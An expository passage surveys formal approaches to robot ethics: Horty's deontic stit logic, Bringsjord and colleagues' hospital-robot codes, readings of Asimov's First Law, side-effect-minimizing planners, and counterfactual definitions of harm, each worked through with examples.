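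"Jade ought to see to it that P" is written ⊙ⱼ P. In Lyon and van Berkel's version, each agent has a set of ideal worlds, and ⊙ⱼ P is true if P holds in all of Jade's. The set must consist of whole choices, since Jade can't pick a single world within a choice. British traffic law makes keeping left ideal, so Jade's ideal worlds are w1 and w3, and Kai's are w1 and w2. Jade therefore ought to see to it that she is on the left. It is false that she ought to see to it that there is no collision, because the cyclists collide in w3, which is one of her ideal worlds. If both cyclists do what they ought to, the result is w1 and they pass safely.

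### Horty's account of what an agent ought to do

Traffic law supplied the ideal worlds for the cyclists. The philosopher John Horty wanted to derive them from how good the outcomes are. Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, borrowed the idea of dominance from decision theory, and his 2001 book developed it into the logic that later work on robots uses. Shea-Blymyer sets out the definitions, which come to this:

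1. Give every possible course of events a value, the same for all agents.
2. List the combinations of choices that the other agents might make. Each combination is one background state.
3. Compare two of the agent's choices, K and K′. K′ is at least as good as K if, in every background state, each possible result of K′ is worth at least as much as each possible result of K. K′ dominates K if this is true and the reverse is false.
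4. Call a choice optimal if no other choice dominates it.
5. The agent ought to see to it that P if every optimal choice guarantees P.

Suppose it is getting dark and Jade can turn her lamp on or leave it off. The values might be as follows:

| Jade's choice | Kai keeps left | Kai keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 10 | 4 |
| Lamp off | 8 | 0 |

Turning the lamp on is better whatever Kai does, so it dominates. It is Jade's only optimal choice, and she ought to see to it that her lamp is on.

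Jade has no duty to keep to a particular side, however, because both choices are optimal. Suppose a safe pass on the left is worth 10, a safe pass on the right 9, and a collision 0. The better side for Jade is then whichever one Kai keeps to, so neither choice dominates the other.

This example also shows why putting the agent's name inside SDL's operator, as in "it ought to be that Jade keeps left", isn't enough. If only the best world, w1, counts as ideal, then it ought to be that Jade keeps left, because she does so in w1. This holds even though Kai may be coming towards her on the other side and keeping left may cause the crash. Horty argued that what an agent ought to do is separate from what it ought to be that the agent does, and Bringsjord and colleagues adopted his operator for this reason.

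The logic does not need values. Tim Lyon's thesis, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021), uses ideal worlds for each agent instead. Lyon and van Berkel showed in 2019 that models with values can be converted into equivalent models without them.

### Murakami's axioms

Definitions in terms of worlds tell a logician when a formula is true. A theorem prover needs axioms to work from, and Yuko Murakami supplied them for Horty's logic in 2004. They fall into groups, here with an example of each kind from the two cyclists:

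| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| What is settled | If it is settled that the road has two lanes, then it has two lanes |
| What an agent sees to | If Jade sees to it that she is on the left, then she is on the left |
| What an agent ought to do | If Jade ought to see to it that she is on the left, then it is not the case that she ought to see to it that she is not |
| Links between the operators | If Jade ought to see to it that she is on the left, then she can |
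| Identity of agents | If "Jade" and "the cyclist in red" are the same person, they see to the same things |
| Independence of agents | If Jade can see to it that she is on the left, and Kai can see to it that he is on the right, then both can happen together |

The principle that "ought" implies "can" will matter for the First Law. Lyon and van Berkel prove it. Suppose Jade ought to see to it that P. She has at least one ideal world, and every other world in the same choice is ideal too. Because these worlds are all ideal, P holds in all of them. Making that choice therefore guarantees P, so Jade can see to it that P.

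Murakami restricted "ought" to formulas about what an agent does, on the grounds that a duty makes sense only when it goes with an action. She proved the axioms complete, meaning that every formula true in all of Horty's models has a proof. She also proved the logic decidable, so a program can always determine in finite time whether a formula is a theorem.

Her proof also implies that any formula true in some model is true in a finite model where the only values are 0 and 1, so the language can't express how much worse one outcome is than another. Weld and Etzioni accepted the same loss when they used limits on plans instead of utility functions. Horty's operator also inherits Ross's paradox, which Murakami notes affects every logic in which a duty carries over to whatever it implies.

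### A hospital with two robots

Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that robots should perform only those actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic." Human overseers choose a code of ethics written in English. Logicians translate it into formulas, then add general truths about time, events and agents, and particular facts such as a hospital's floor plan. Every meaningful action needs a proof that it is at least permissible, in a style close enough to ordinary mathematical argument for people to read. If the software can't determine whether an action is permissible, the robot pauses and consults humans.

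Their example takes place in an intensive-care unit at night, in what was then the future year of 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient, H1, who is on life support and likely to recover. Robot R2 looks after H2, who is in fair condition but in extreme pain and needs a very expensive drug. Each robot could do something terrible:

- *term*: R1 ends H1's life support without authorization, to provide organs for five people who will otherwise soon die.
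- *delay*: R2 delays H2's pain medication, to save the hospital money.

There are four candidate codes. With ⊙₁ for "R1 ought to see to it that" and ⊙₂ for the same duty on R2, they require the following:

| Code | Character | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| J | harsh utilitarian, covers R1 only | ⊙₁ term |
| O | common sense, covers R2 only | ⊙₂ ¬delay |
| J* | J extended to R2 | ⊙₁ term and ⊙₂ delay |
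| O* | O extended to R1 | ⊙₁ ¬term and ⊙₂ ¬delay |

(The O in these names has nothing to do with SDL's operator.) Bringsjord and colleagues then label the four possible outcomes. They use symbols instead of numbers so as not to suggest that outcomes must have utilities:

| R1 | R2 | Label | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps life support on | gives the drug | +!! | the desired outcome |
| keeps life support on | delays the drug | − | bad, but not very bad by comparison |
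| ends life support | gives the drug | −! | quite bad |
| ends life support | delays the drug | −!! | the worst |

The codes concern what the robots ought to do, but the outcomes depend on what they actually do, so Bringsjord and colleagues assume that the robots meet their obligations. They then query the software for each code to check whether the best outcome, +!!, follows.

| Code | What the robots do | Possible outcomes | Does +!! follow? |
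|---|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support; R2's action is open | −! or −!! | No |
| O | R2 gives the drug; R1's action is open | +!! or −! | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug | −!! | No |
| O* | R1 keeps life support on and R2 gives the drug | +!! | Yes |

Code O* guarantees the best outcome, +!!. It contains O, which says that R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not delayed, and adds that R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end. Both robots are assumed to do as they ought, and these two actions together are the condition for +!!. Code O fails for a different reason from J and J*. It is compatible with the best outcome but can't guarantee it, because it places no duty on R1.

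Readers can repeat this with any standard theorem prover for first-order logic. First-order logic has symbols for "all" and "some" but not for "ought", so readers write each deontic operator as a function and add a predicate T for "is a theorem". The duty that O* places on R1 becomes `O-star ==> T(o(r1,n(term)))`.

### What the proof establishes

The software didn't work out that killing a patient for her organs is wrong. O* already forbids both bad actions, and the best outcome is described as one in which neither occurs. The ranking of outcomes also favours O*, since it includes H1 and H2 but omits the five people waiting for organs, who are the whole reason for J. A supporter of J would rank the outcomes differently, and the same query could then select J*.

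If the four labels are treated as values, ranked from best to worst as +!!, −, −! and −!!, then keeping life support on is better for R1 to choose whatever R2 does, and giving the drug is better for R2 to choose whatever R1 does. Both choices dominate, so under Horty's definitions the two obligations in O* follow from the ranking alone, and those in J and J* are false. Once the overseers have ranked the outcomes this way, they no longer need to choose between the codes.

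Obedience is also an assumption. As Bringsjord and colleagues write it, if a robot ought to see to it that it ought to see to it that P, then it does see to it that P:

⊙(⊙P) → ΔP

They describe this doubled obligation as stricter than an ordinary one, but the codes contain only ordinary obligations. In Horty's logic, an ordinary obligation implies the doubled one, because what an agent ought to do at a given moment doesn't depend on which choice it makes. The assumption therefore amounts to saying that the robots do everything they ought to do. Bringsjord and colleagues compare it to a well-known theorem about necessity. But the assumption can't be a theorem of Horty's logic, because Lyon and van Berkel use a consistent case in which Jade ought to keep left, can keep left, and keeps right.

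The four queries also don't test the rule that a robot may do only what it can prove permissible. Under code O, this rule would stop R1 from ending life support, because R1 can't prove that doing so is permissible. Leaving the machine on would lead to the best outcome, but R1 can't prove that this is permissible either. It would have to suspend its behaviour and wait for a human, which is a risky default for a robot in charge of life support.

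The exercise did find a real gap, because O has no rule about R1. That is obvious in a code with one rule, but in a code with hundreds of rules for dozens of machines, a failed proof could reveal an omission that no reader had noticed.

A failed proof is most useful when the software can explain it. Lyon and van Berkel point out that the original implementation, which the same three writers published in 2005, had no search procedure guaranteed to stop, didn't construct explicit proofs itself, and gave no explanation when it failed. Their own algorithm always stops and returns either a proof or a counter-model, a situation where the formula is false. For the claim that Jade avoids a collision by keeping left, it could return w3, where Kai keeps right. The algorithm can also work out an agent's duties, whether a proposed choice complies with them, and whether the agent can still fulfil them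 all together.

### The limits they admitted

Bringsjord and colleagues named three problems. First, their method assumed that robots always behave well. Second, robots would work alongside people who don't. Third, SDL produces contradictions when it is used to express what someone should do after breaking a duty, which is known as Chisholm's paradox.

The second was speed, because proofs tend to take longer in a more expressive logic. They expected a robot's code, background truths and local facts to total no more than about four million formulas, and cited evidence that provers could already reason over sets of that size fast enough. But proof time doesn't depend only on the number of formulas, since the search for a single proof about several agents can take exponentially long.

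The method also applies only to situations where ethicists and computer scientists can state the governing principles in clear English, since otherwise there is nothing to formalize. Bringsjord and colleagues strongly recommended against building robots for life-or-death situations where the principles can't be stated this way.

### Two readings of the First Law

The hospital code names two robots and two actions. Asimov's First Law concerns all robots, all humans and every kind of injury, and Bringsjord and colleagues said in a footnote that it needs a more expressive logic than the one in their example. Murakami's language has names for agents but no way to say "for every agent" or "for every state of affairs". The formula in the footnote uses both:

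∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙ₓ¬p))

Injurious(p, y) still has no test behind it, but even with a perfect one it would matter exactly what duty the formula imposes. "You ought to see to it that nobody is hurt" might mean "don't hurt anybody" or "stop anybody from getting hurt". The stit operator can tell these apart:

- Duty to refrain: ⊙ₓ¬Δₓp, "x ought to see to it that x does not see to it that p".
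- Duty to prevent: ⊙ₓ¬p, "x ought to see to it that p does not happen".

The footnote contains the duty to prevent. To get the duty to refrain, replace the end of the formula:

∀x ∀y ∀p ((Robot(x) ∧ Human(y)) → (Injurious(p, y) → ⊙ₓ¬Δₓp))

The duty to prevent harm implies the duty to refrain from causing it, since a robot that makes sure nobody is hurt can't also make sure that somebody is. The duty to refrain doesn't imply the duty to prevent.

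Suppose Jade is a robot, Kai is a human, and p is "they collide". The duty to refrain is then too weak. In this logic, an agent "sees to it" that something happens only if its choice guarantees it. Neither of the robot's choices guarantees a collision, because Kai can always avoid one by picking the right side. The robot therefore keeps its duty even if it swerves straight at him, and so does a robot that fires a gun with a 90% chance of hitting someone. The duty permits any action that risks a human life, as long as harm isn't guaranteed.

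The duty to prevent is too strong. It would require the robot to guarantee that there is no collision, and neither of its choices guarantees that. In the logic, "ought" implies "can", so the formula contradicts the logic by giving the robot this duty. The formula covers every robot and every injurious state of affairs, so it also gives a robot in Oslo the duty to prevent a fall in Tokyo.

Prevention is harder still because of independence of agents, which means that every combination of the choices available to agents at the same moment is possible. If Sam has a choice that is certain to injure someone, no choice the robot makes at that moment can rule the injury out. The robot has to act earlier, for example by taking the weapon away before Sam has that choice. Expressing this requires a logic that covers more than one moment, and Lyon and van Berkel's logic covers only one.

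A designer could limit the duty to cases where the robot is able to help. With ◇ for "it is possible that", the last part of the formula would become:

(Injurious(p, y) ∧ ◇Δₓ¬p) → ⊙ₓ¬p

The robot in Oslo then has no duty to Tokyo. However, a robot that can save either of two people but not both would have a duty to save each of them, which brings back the contradiction.

Traffic law avoids both problems by regulating conduct. Each cyclist can guarantee alone that they obey "keep left", and no collision happens if both do. However, someone has to know the road well enough to choose such a rule, and the rule covers only the harm its designer had in mind.

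A later system from the same laboratory attaches the duty to an action. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, imagine guns controlled by software that reasons about ethics. In a simulation, the software proves that a person a ought not to perform the action α, written O(a, ¬α), because firing would stop an innocent person from ever pursuing any goal again. It then locks the gun, enforcing a duty that belongs to the human. The logic can quantify over agents and has operators for knowledge, belief and intention, so it is much more expressive than the one in the hospital example. The simulated cases were deliberately simple. On an Apple laptop, the software took less than a second to prove that it must lock the attacker's gun, and in a second simulation it took three seconds to prove that it must not stop the police from shooting him.

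### Deriving duties from what actions do

In the hospital example, people wrote the obligations by hand. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) derives them from the likely results of each action. The agent considers a set of worlds possible, and each world has a number for how desirable it is. The expected value of an action is the average desirability of the worlds that the agent would consider possible after it. The agent ought to perform action α under condition φ if φ is true after α and no other available action has a higher expected value.

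The main example is a known puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, and blocking the wrong one kills all ten. If the rescuer blocks neither, the water divides and one miner dies. The expected numbers of survivors are:

- Block A: (10 + 0) / 2 = 5
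- Block B: (0 + 10) / 2 = 5
- Block neither: (9 + 9) / 2 = 9

The rescuer ought to block neither shaft, but dominance doesn't give this answer. If the logic treats the miners' location as open, none of the three actions dominates another. If it treats the location as settled, say in shaft A, the rescuer ought to block A, even though she can't know the miners are there.

Another example produces a duty to prevent harm. Alice is about to treat a patient. One drug almost always works, but never on people with a certain allergy. The other works 40% of the time on everybody. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy. Weighting the two possibilities equally gives the first drug an expected value of (100 + 0) / 2 = 50, against 40 for the second, so she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells her, the first drug's expected value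 drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second, so Bethany ought to tell her.

The figure of 50 depends on the assumption that all the worlds an agent considers possible are equally likely. If the real chance of an allergy were above 60%, the second drug would be the better choice from the start. Cignarale plans to add probabilities and leaves permissions and prohibitions for later. A rule against harm is a prohibition, so the First Law still has no direct counterpart in this logic. The obligations also depend on the desirability numbers. If each life counts as 1, ending H1's life support saves five lives and loses one, so the logic makes it obligatory, as code J did.

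One of the printed axioms also needs the further condition that α be the best action available. As printed, it implies that if α is possible and it is not the case that the agent ought to do α given φ, then the agent ought to do α given not-φ. Blocking shaft A is never the best action in the puzzle, so it is not the case that the rescuer ought to block A given that the miners are in A. The axiom would then imply that she ought to block A given that they are *not* in A, which is false by the logic's own definition.

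### Duties that actions create

Some duties begin only when an agent acts. The pothole robot had no duty to clear the highway until it parked a steamroller there. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) describes such duties in the situation calculus, a logical language that AI researchers have long used to reason about change. A situation is the sequence of actions so far. Oblg(φ, s) means that φ is obligatory in situation s, and it is true if φ holds in every situation that is ideal relative to s.

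In an example from Kalala and colleagues, an agent unlocks a door, which creates an obligation that the door be locked. The obligation remains while the agent moves around the building. Locking the door ends it and creates another, that the manager be notified, which ends when the agent notifies the manager. In general, a particular action creates an obligation, which lasts until the agent fulfils it. Kalala and colleagues also extend regression, the method of working backwards through actions, so that a program can answer questions about current obligations using facts about the initial situation.

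A restore constraint could also require the door to be locked again by the end of a plan. The obligation adds a record of what still has to happen, which a program can check at any step. But in this framework no obligations hold at the start and only particular actions create them, so a standing duty such as "never injure a human" would have to be handled separately.

Oblg(φ, s) has no place for an agent's name. Kalala and colleagues intend the duty to fall on whoever performed the action, but the formula means only that the door ought to be locked, as it would in SDL. If one robot unlocks the door while another stands beside it, the formula doesn't determine which of them has to lock it. Kalala and colleagues also leave broken obligations for later work, so the framework doesn't yet distinguish a robot that is about to lock the door from one that never will.

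## Defining harm

A dont-disturb constraint protects whatever sentence a designer writes inside it, and the formula for the First Law applies to whatever satisfies the predicate Injurious. Neither defines harm. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) uses a different kind of mathematics but also leaves harm undefined. It describes an agent that prefers other people to suffer low rather than high harm, and represents harm to n people with n variables, harm₁ to harmₙ. A designer who uses it still has to find a way to measure those variables.

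Researchers have tried to define harm by listing harmful conditions, by counting every change that nobody asked for, and by comparing what happened to a person with what would otherwise have happened to her.

### Listing harmful conditions

Gordon's rule "Never delete a user's file" is easy to test, because an operating system already records who owns each file and which commands delete files. But a program can obey this rule and still overwrite the file with zeros, or encrypt it and lose the key. The designer has to think of each of these cases and write another rule for it.

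A robot's test for harm usually measures a proxy. In an example from *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, a person walks among objects that the designer has marked as safe or dangerous. If the robot predicts that she is heading for a dangerous one, it looks for points where it could intercept her. Under its version of the First Law, it ranks options higher the further they keep her from danger. The robot can measure distance, but this works only if the designer has marked every dangerous object. Distance also doesn't account for the robot's own effect on her, so a robot that knocked her over while blocking her path could score well.

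Broadening the definition of harm makes it harder to write a test for it. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) includes a robot rule that mentions only physical harm, a criticism of the rule for omitting other kinds, and a revised rule that adds psychological and emotional harm. A programmer needs three tests for the revised rule instead of one.

### Counting unrequested changes

A designer who can't list everything that matters could try to protect everything. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) describes how a classical planner could do this. One motivating example is a robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to.

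They define a side effect by comparing the final state of a plan with the starting state. With I for the set of fluents true at the start, E for the set true at the end, and G for the set that the goal requires:

- f is a side effect if f is in E but not in I or G. The plan made f true and nobody asked for it.
- ¬f is a side effect if f is in I but not in E. The plan made f false.

The simplest policy is to choose a plan with as few side effects as possible. In the disk example, this gives the wrong answer:

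| Plan | Side effects | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Delete paper.tex | the file no longer exists | 1 |
| Archive paper.tex, then delete it | the file no longer exists; a copy is on tape | 2 |

The planner deletes the only copy of the paper, because making a backup is also a change that nobody requested.

Klassen and colleagues rewrote the planning problem so that existing planners could minimize side effects. Many planners can already find the plan with the lowest total action cost, so in the rewritten problem only side effects add to the cost. The original actions cost 0. Once the goal holds, the planner takes a special action, "end", which rules out any more of the original actions. It then has to check off every fluent that the goal doesn't mention, which costs 0 if the fluent still has its starting value and 1 if it has changed. The lowest-cost plan for the rewritten problem therefore begins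 with a plan for the original problem that has the fewest side effects.

Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, use a similar measure. For a plan π with starting state I and final state E, they define its disruption as:

D(π) = |I △ E|

The symbol △ means the set of fluents that are in one state but not the other, and the bars mean the size of that set. In their example, a truck at C has to take a green package from C to A and a blue package from B to C. Two plans are equally short:

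| | Deliver blue first | Deliver green first |
|---|---|---|
| True at the start | green at C, blue at B, truck at C | green at C, blue at B, truck at C |
| True at the end | green at A, blue at C, truck at A | green at A, blue at C, truck at C |
| Disruption | 6 | 4 |

The second plan is better because the truck ends up where it began, which is useful if C is its depot. Disruption includes the changes the goal requires, but these add the same amount to every plan that reaches it. The measure therefore ranks plans in the same order as Klassen and colleagues' count and also favours deleting the paper without a backup.

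Pozanco and colleagues differ from Klassen and colleagues mainly in also considering the plan's cost. Under Klassen and colleagues' scheme, a plan with a thousand actions ranks above a plan with three if it has one fewer side effect. Pozanco and colleagues minimize the plan's ordinary cost plus ω times its disruption, where the designer chooses the weight ω.

They give two ways of calculating this. The "lazy" method compares the states after the plan has reached its goal, so it is exact but gives the planner no guidance along the way. The "eager" method adds a penalty to each action for every fluent that it moves away from its starting value. This can overcount, because a later action may undo the change. If loading a package removes it from its location and puts it in the truck, the eager method gives the two plans scores of 10 and 9 instead of 6 and 4. It still ranks the right plan first,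 but by a smaller margin.

### What the count leaves out

The truck example shows a problem with treating all fluents alike. Moving a package changes two fluents, one for its old location and one for its new location. Injuring a person might change only one, "Kai is injured". If a robot has to either push a package out of its way or run into Kai, running into Kai changes fewer fluents.

Klassen and colleagues suggest that a designer could give more weight to some changes, such as breaking a vase. This would work, but somebody would have to decide how bad each change is, and counting changes was attractive because it seemed to avoid that decision.

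Weights can't account for a fact that no fluent represents. If the planner's description of the room can't represent a broken vase, breaking the vase leaves the state the same and the count at zero. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that people usually design planning problems by hand for one task, often without the symbols needed to represent side effects. They expected side effects to become a more pressing problem as programs learn richer descriptions from data, because a planner would then have many more of them to deal with.

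### Counting what other agents can no longer do

Klassen and colleagues' other measures depend on who a change affects. A robot that keeps a screwdriver changes very little, but the change matters to anyone who needs the screwdriver next.

A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan and can't reach it afterwards. The planner receives a list of possible goals, each with a weight and the agent that might pursue it. A plan's score is the total weight of the goals that their agents can no longer reach, so lower is better. The weight can represent how likely the agent is to want the goal, or how important it is that the agent be free to choose it.

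Their main example involves a robot truck, a beaver and a raccoon on a grid. The truck's goal is to reach a factory, but it leaves oil on every cell it touches, and the animals can't enter an oily cell. The beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals and the score is 3. The truck can also clean up to three cells, and cleaning the right ones on its way keeps the tree and the fountain reachable, which lowers the score to 1.

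The raccoon now has to take a different route than it had planned. Klassen and colleagues call this a policy side effect, meaning that the agent can still reach its goal, but not by following its existing plan. The cleaner route has two policy side effects, one for the blocked goal and one for the raccoon's detour.

This approach handles the disk example better. Suppose the user can copy files back from tape, and one goal on the list is to have paper.tex on the disk. Deleting the only copy scores 1 because it makes that goal unreachable. Archiving the paper to tape before deleting it scores 0 because the user can restore it.

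To minimize the score, the planner must work out what the other agents could do. In the rewritten problem, it saves a copy of the state after the robot reaches its own goal. It then acts as each of the other agents in turn, tries to reach that agent's goal, and restores the saved state before the next attempt. Each goal it gives up on adds its weight to the score.

Klassen and colleagues tested these methods on twelve problems, with every weight set to 1. Three of them show how counting changes and counting blocked goals can differ:

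| Problem | Side effects: ordinary plan | Side effects: fewest-changes plan | Blocked goals: ordinary plan | Blocked goals: fewest-changes plan | Blocked goals: goal-preserving plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 17 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Storage (c) | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Floortile (a) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the wildlife problem, minimizing changes removed four side effects without helping either animal. In the floortile problem, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. In the storage problem, minimizing changes worked as well as protecting the goals directly. Klassen and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the details of each problem, and present the experiments as a proof of concept.

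Protecting other agents' goals also took longer. On the wildlife problem, ordinary planning took half a second and goal-preserving planning took 38 seconds. Irrelevant objects slowed down preparing the rewritten problem too. In one storage problem, tripling the number of objects raised the preparation time from about 1 second to about 49.

The method protects only the goals on the list, and a robot could disrupt other people's goals to preserve the listed ones. It considers only what someone can do immediately after the robot finishes, so it can miss longer sequences of goals. It also treats harm as a loss of options. Killing Kai would block all his goals, but hurting him would add nothing to the score if he could still do everything on the list.

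### Comparing with what would otherwise have happened

All these measures compare the world after a plan with the world before it. This is reasonable in classical planning, because nothing changes unless the agent changes it. But in a hospital, patients get better or worse on their own. If a patient with a fatal disease dies after taking a useless drug, the comparison shows a loss, even though the drug did her no harm.

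Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, therefore compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They start from the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They replace "without it" with a specific default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm of action a in situation x with outcome y is:

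h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(default, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y))

Here y\* is an outcome that the default action might have produced, and P is its probability given what actually happened. U measures how good the result is for the person affected. The formula adds up how much better off she would have been under the default action, weighted by probability, and leaves out the cases where she would have been worse off.

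The probabilities come from a structural causal model, which calculates each variable from its causes and background factors. To find out what would have happened, a program works out which background factors fit the facts, keeps them fixed, changes the action and recalculates the outcome.

In the main example from Richens and colleagues, half of patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both lead to an 80% survival rate, but Richens and colleagues note that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

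Their model has three independent background factors. Half of patients are robust, which means they would recover untreated. Forty percent are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. If survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment, the calculation is:

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who dies | resistant patients who are not robust | allergic patients |
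| Probability of death | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability that a patient dies but would have lived untreated | 0 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0.1 |
| Expected benefit | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both treatments, the same as the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default. An agent that only maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit.

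To make an agent take the difference into account, they subtract λ times the harm from its utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. With λ = 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Simply penalizing deaths after Treatment 2 more than deaths after Treatment 1 would be an unreliable alternative. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action, even after retraining. An action is needlessly harmful if another would be at least as good for the person and cause less harm.

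They also applied the formula to a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, with a zero dose as the default. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, a small improvement in average symptoms came with a large increase in expected harm, so a somewhat lower dose could cut the harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

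Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that is averse to variable returns never makes the trade, however strong its aversion, and cancels the investment if the aversion is strong enough. It treats market swings as its own doing. An assistant with a strong enough aversion to harm makes the trade, because doing so can't leave Alice worse off than leaving her investment alone.

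### Who chooses the default?

The measured harm depends heavily on the default action. Suppose a patient with the same disease gets no treatment and dies. If the person who failed to treat her was a passer-by with no duty of care, Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default, so the action matches the default and the harm is zero. If the person was a doctor whose guidelines required Treatment 1, they use Treatment 1 as the default. The patient wasn't robust, since she died untreated, and Treatment 1 would have had a 60% chance of curing her, so the harm is 0.6.

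They regard the default as part of the question. Asking whether something was harmful is incomplete without specifying what to compare it with, just as a drug trial measures an effect against a particular alternative.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to use the definition inside an obligation. The First Law was supposed to derive a robot's duties from what is harmful, but in the two cases above, what is harmful depends on whether the person already had a duty to help. If a designer sets the default to "do nothing", a robot that does nothing can never do harm, which removes the First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction.

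Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that comparing an action with a default can also miss harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare reaction far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the harm is zero because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and doesn't have to be the action the doctor ought to take. If the baseline is no treatment, the drug harmed the patient.

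### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default utility instead, which is a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. In their definition, an action harms someone if:

1. the outcome is worse for her than the default utility; and
2. taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit her. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but he had no reason to expect them, so his outcome is no worse than the default. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, not tipping a waiter is a harm in the United States but not in countries where nobody expects a tip.

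In Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm relative to a better alternative outcome is:

max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative outcome) − utility of the actual outcome)

The total harm is the largest value this gives for any alternative that meets the second condition. Suppose Alice's restaurant bill is $100, a 20% tip is normal, and each dollar of tip is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so the default utility is 0.20. If Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, she couldn't have left the full $20, so the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves all $5, the harm is zero. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more does no harm, whereas maximizing the waiter's utility would require her to leave all $30.

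The choice of default can still decide whether an action counts as harm. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case much like the choice behind the hospital code J, in which the organs of a healthy man, Billy, could save five dying patients. They take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that taking Billy's organs harms him while leaving him alone harms nobody. But their definition doesn't support the second part. The five patients are alive now and will die without the organs. Death is worse than their default, and leaving Billy alone causes it, so under the definition it harms all five. To conclude that it harms nobody, Beckers and colleagues would have to set the default for the five to the death they already face.

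They also suggest adding a large penalty when a policy concentrates harm on a small group, which could protect Billy even if all five deaths count. The designer would have to decide in advance which groups to protect and how large the penalty should be.

### Harms that another cause would have produced

In one thought experiment, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so if we judge harm simply by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, the heart attack did not harm him. Philosophers call this preemption, because one cause acts before another can. Preemption could easily matter for weapons. Beckers and colleagues imagine a drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before a rebel group would have killed everyone there, and by the same comparison the drone did no harm.

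Beckers and colleagues solve this with a more careful definition of causation. To test whether the heart attack caused the death, they imagine that the heart attack didn't happen but allow some other facts to stay fixed. Because Batman was already dead, the cannonball did not kill him. If that fact stays fixed and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death. If being alive is the default, the heart attack also harmed him.

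Richens and colleagues get the same result by choosing which causal paths to include. In their version, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Alice's theft affects Bob both directly and indirectly, by stopping Eve. If the calculation leaves out the path through Eve, Bob would have kept his clubs had Alice not stolen them, so Alice has harmed him.

However, the modeller has to choose the paths, and the right choice varies from case to case. Richens and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Alice shoots Bob, who is Eve's captive, to spare him from being tortured to death. The two cases have identical causal models, yet most people would blame Alice for the theft and might excuse the shooting. Richens and colleagues measure only the direct harm of the theft, but for the shooting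 they include the effect on Eve, because preventing the torture was Alice's reason for acting. Beckers and colleagues object that this freedom lets a modeller adjust the result, and they want a principled way to choose the paths.

Beckers and colleagues' own definition has the opposite problem, since it allows so many facts to stay fixed that it can find harm where there was none. Richens and colleagues give the example of an officer who sees one of his soldiers drowning. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. The first sniper didn't fire, and the definition allows that fact to stay fixed. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way.

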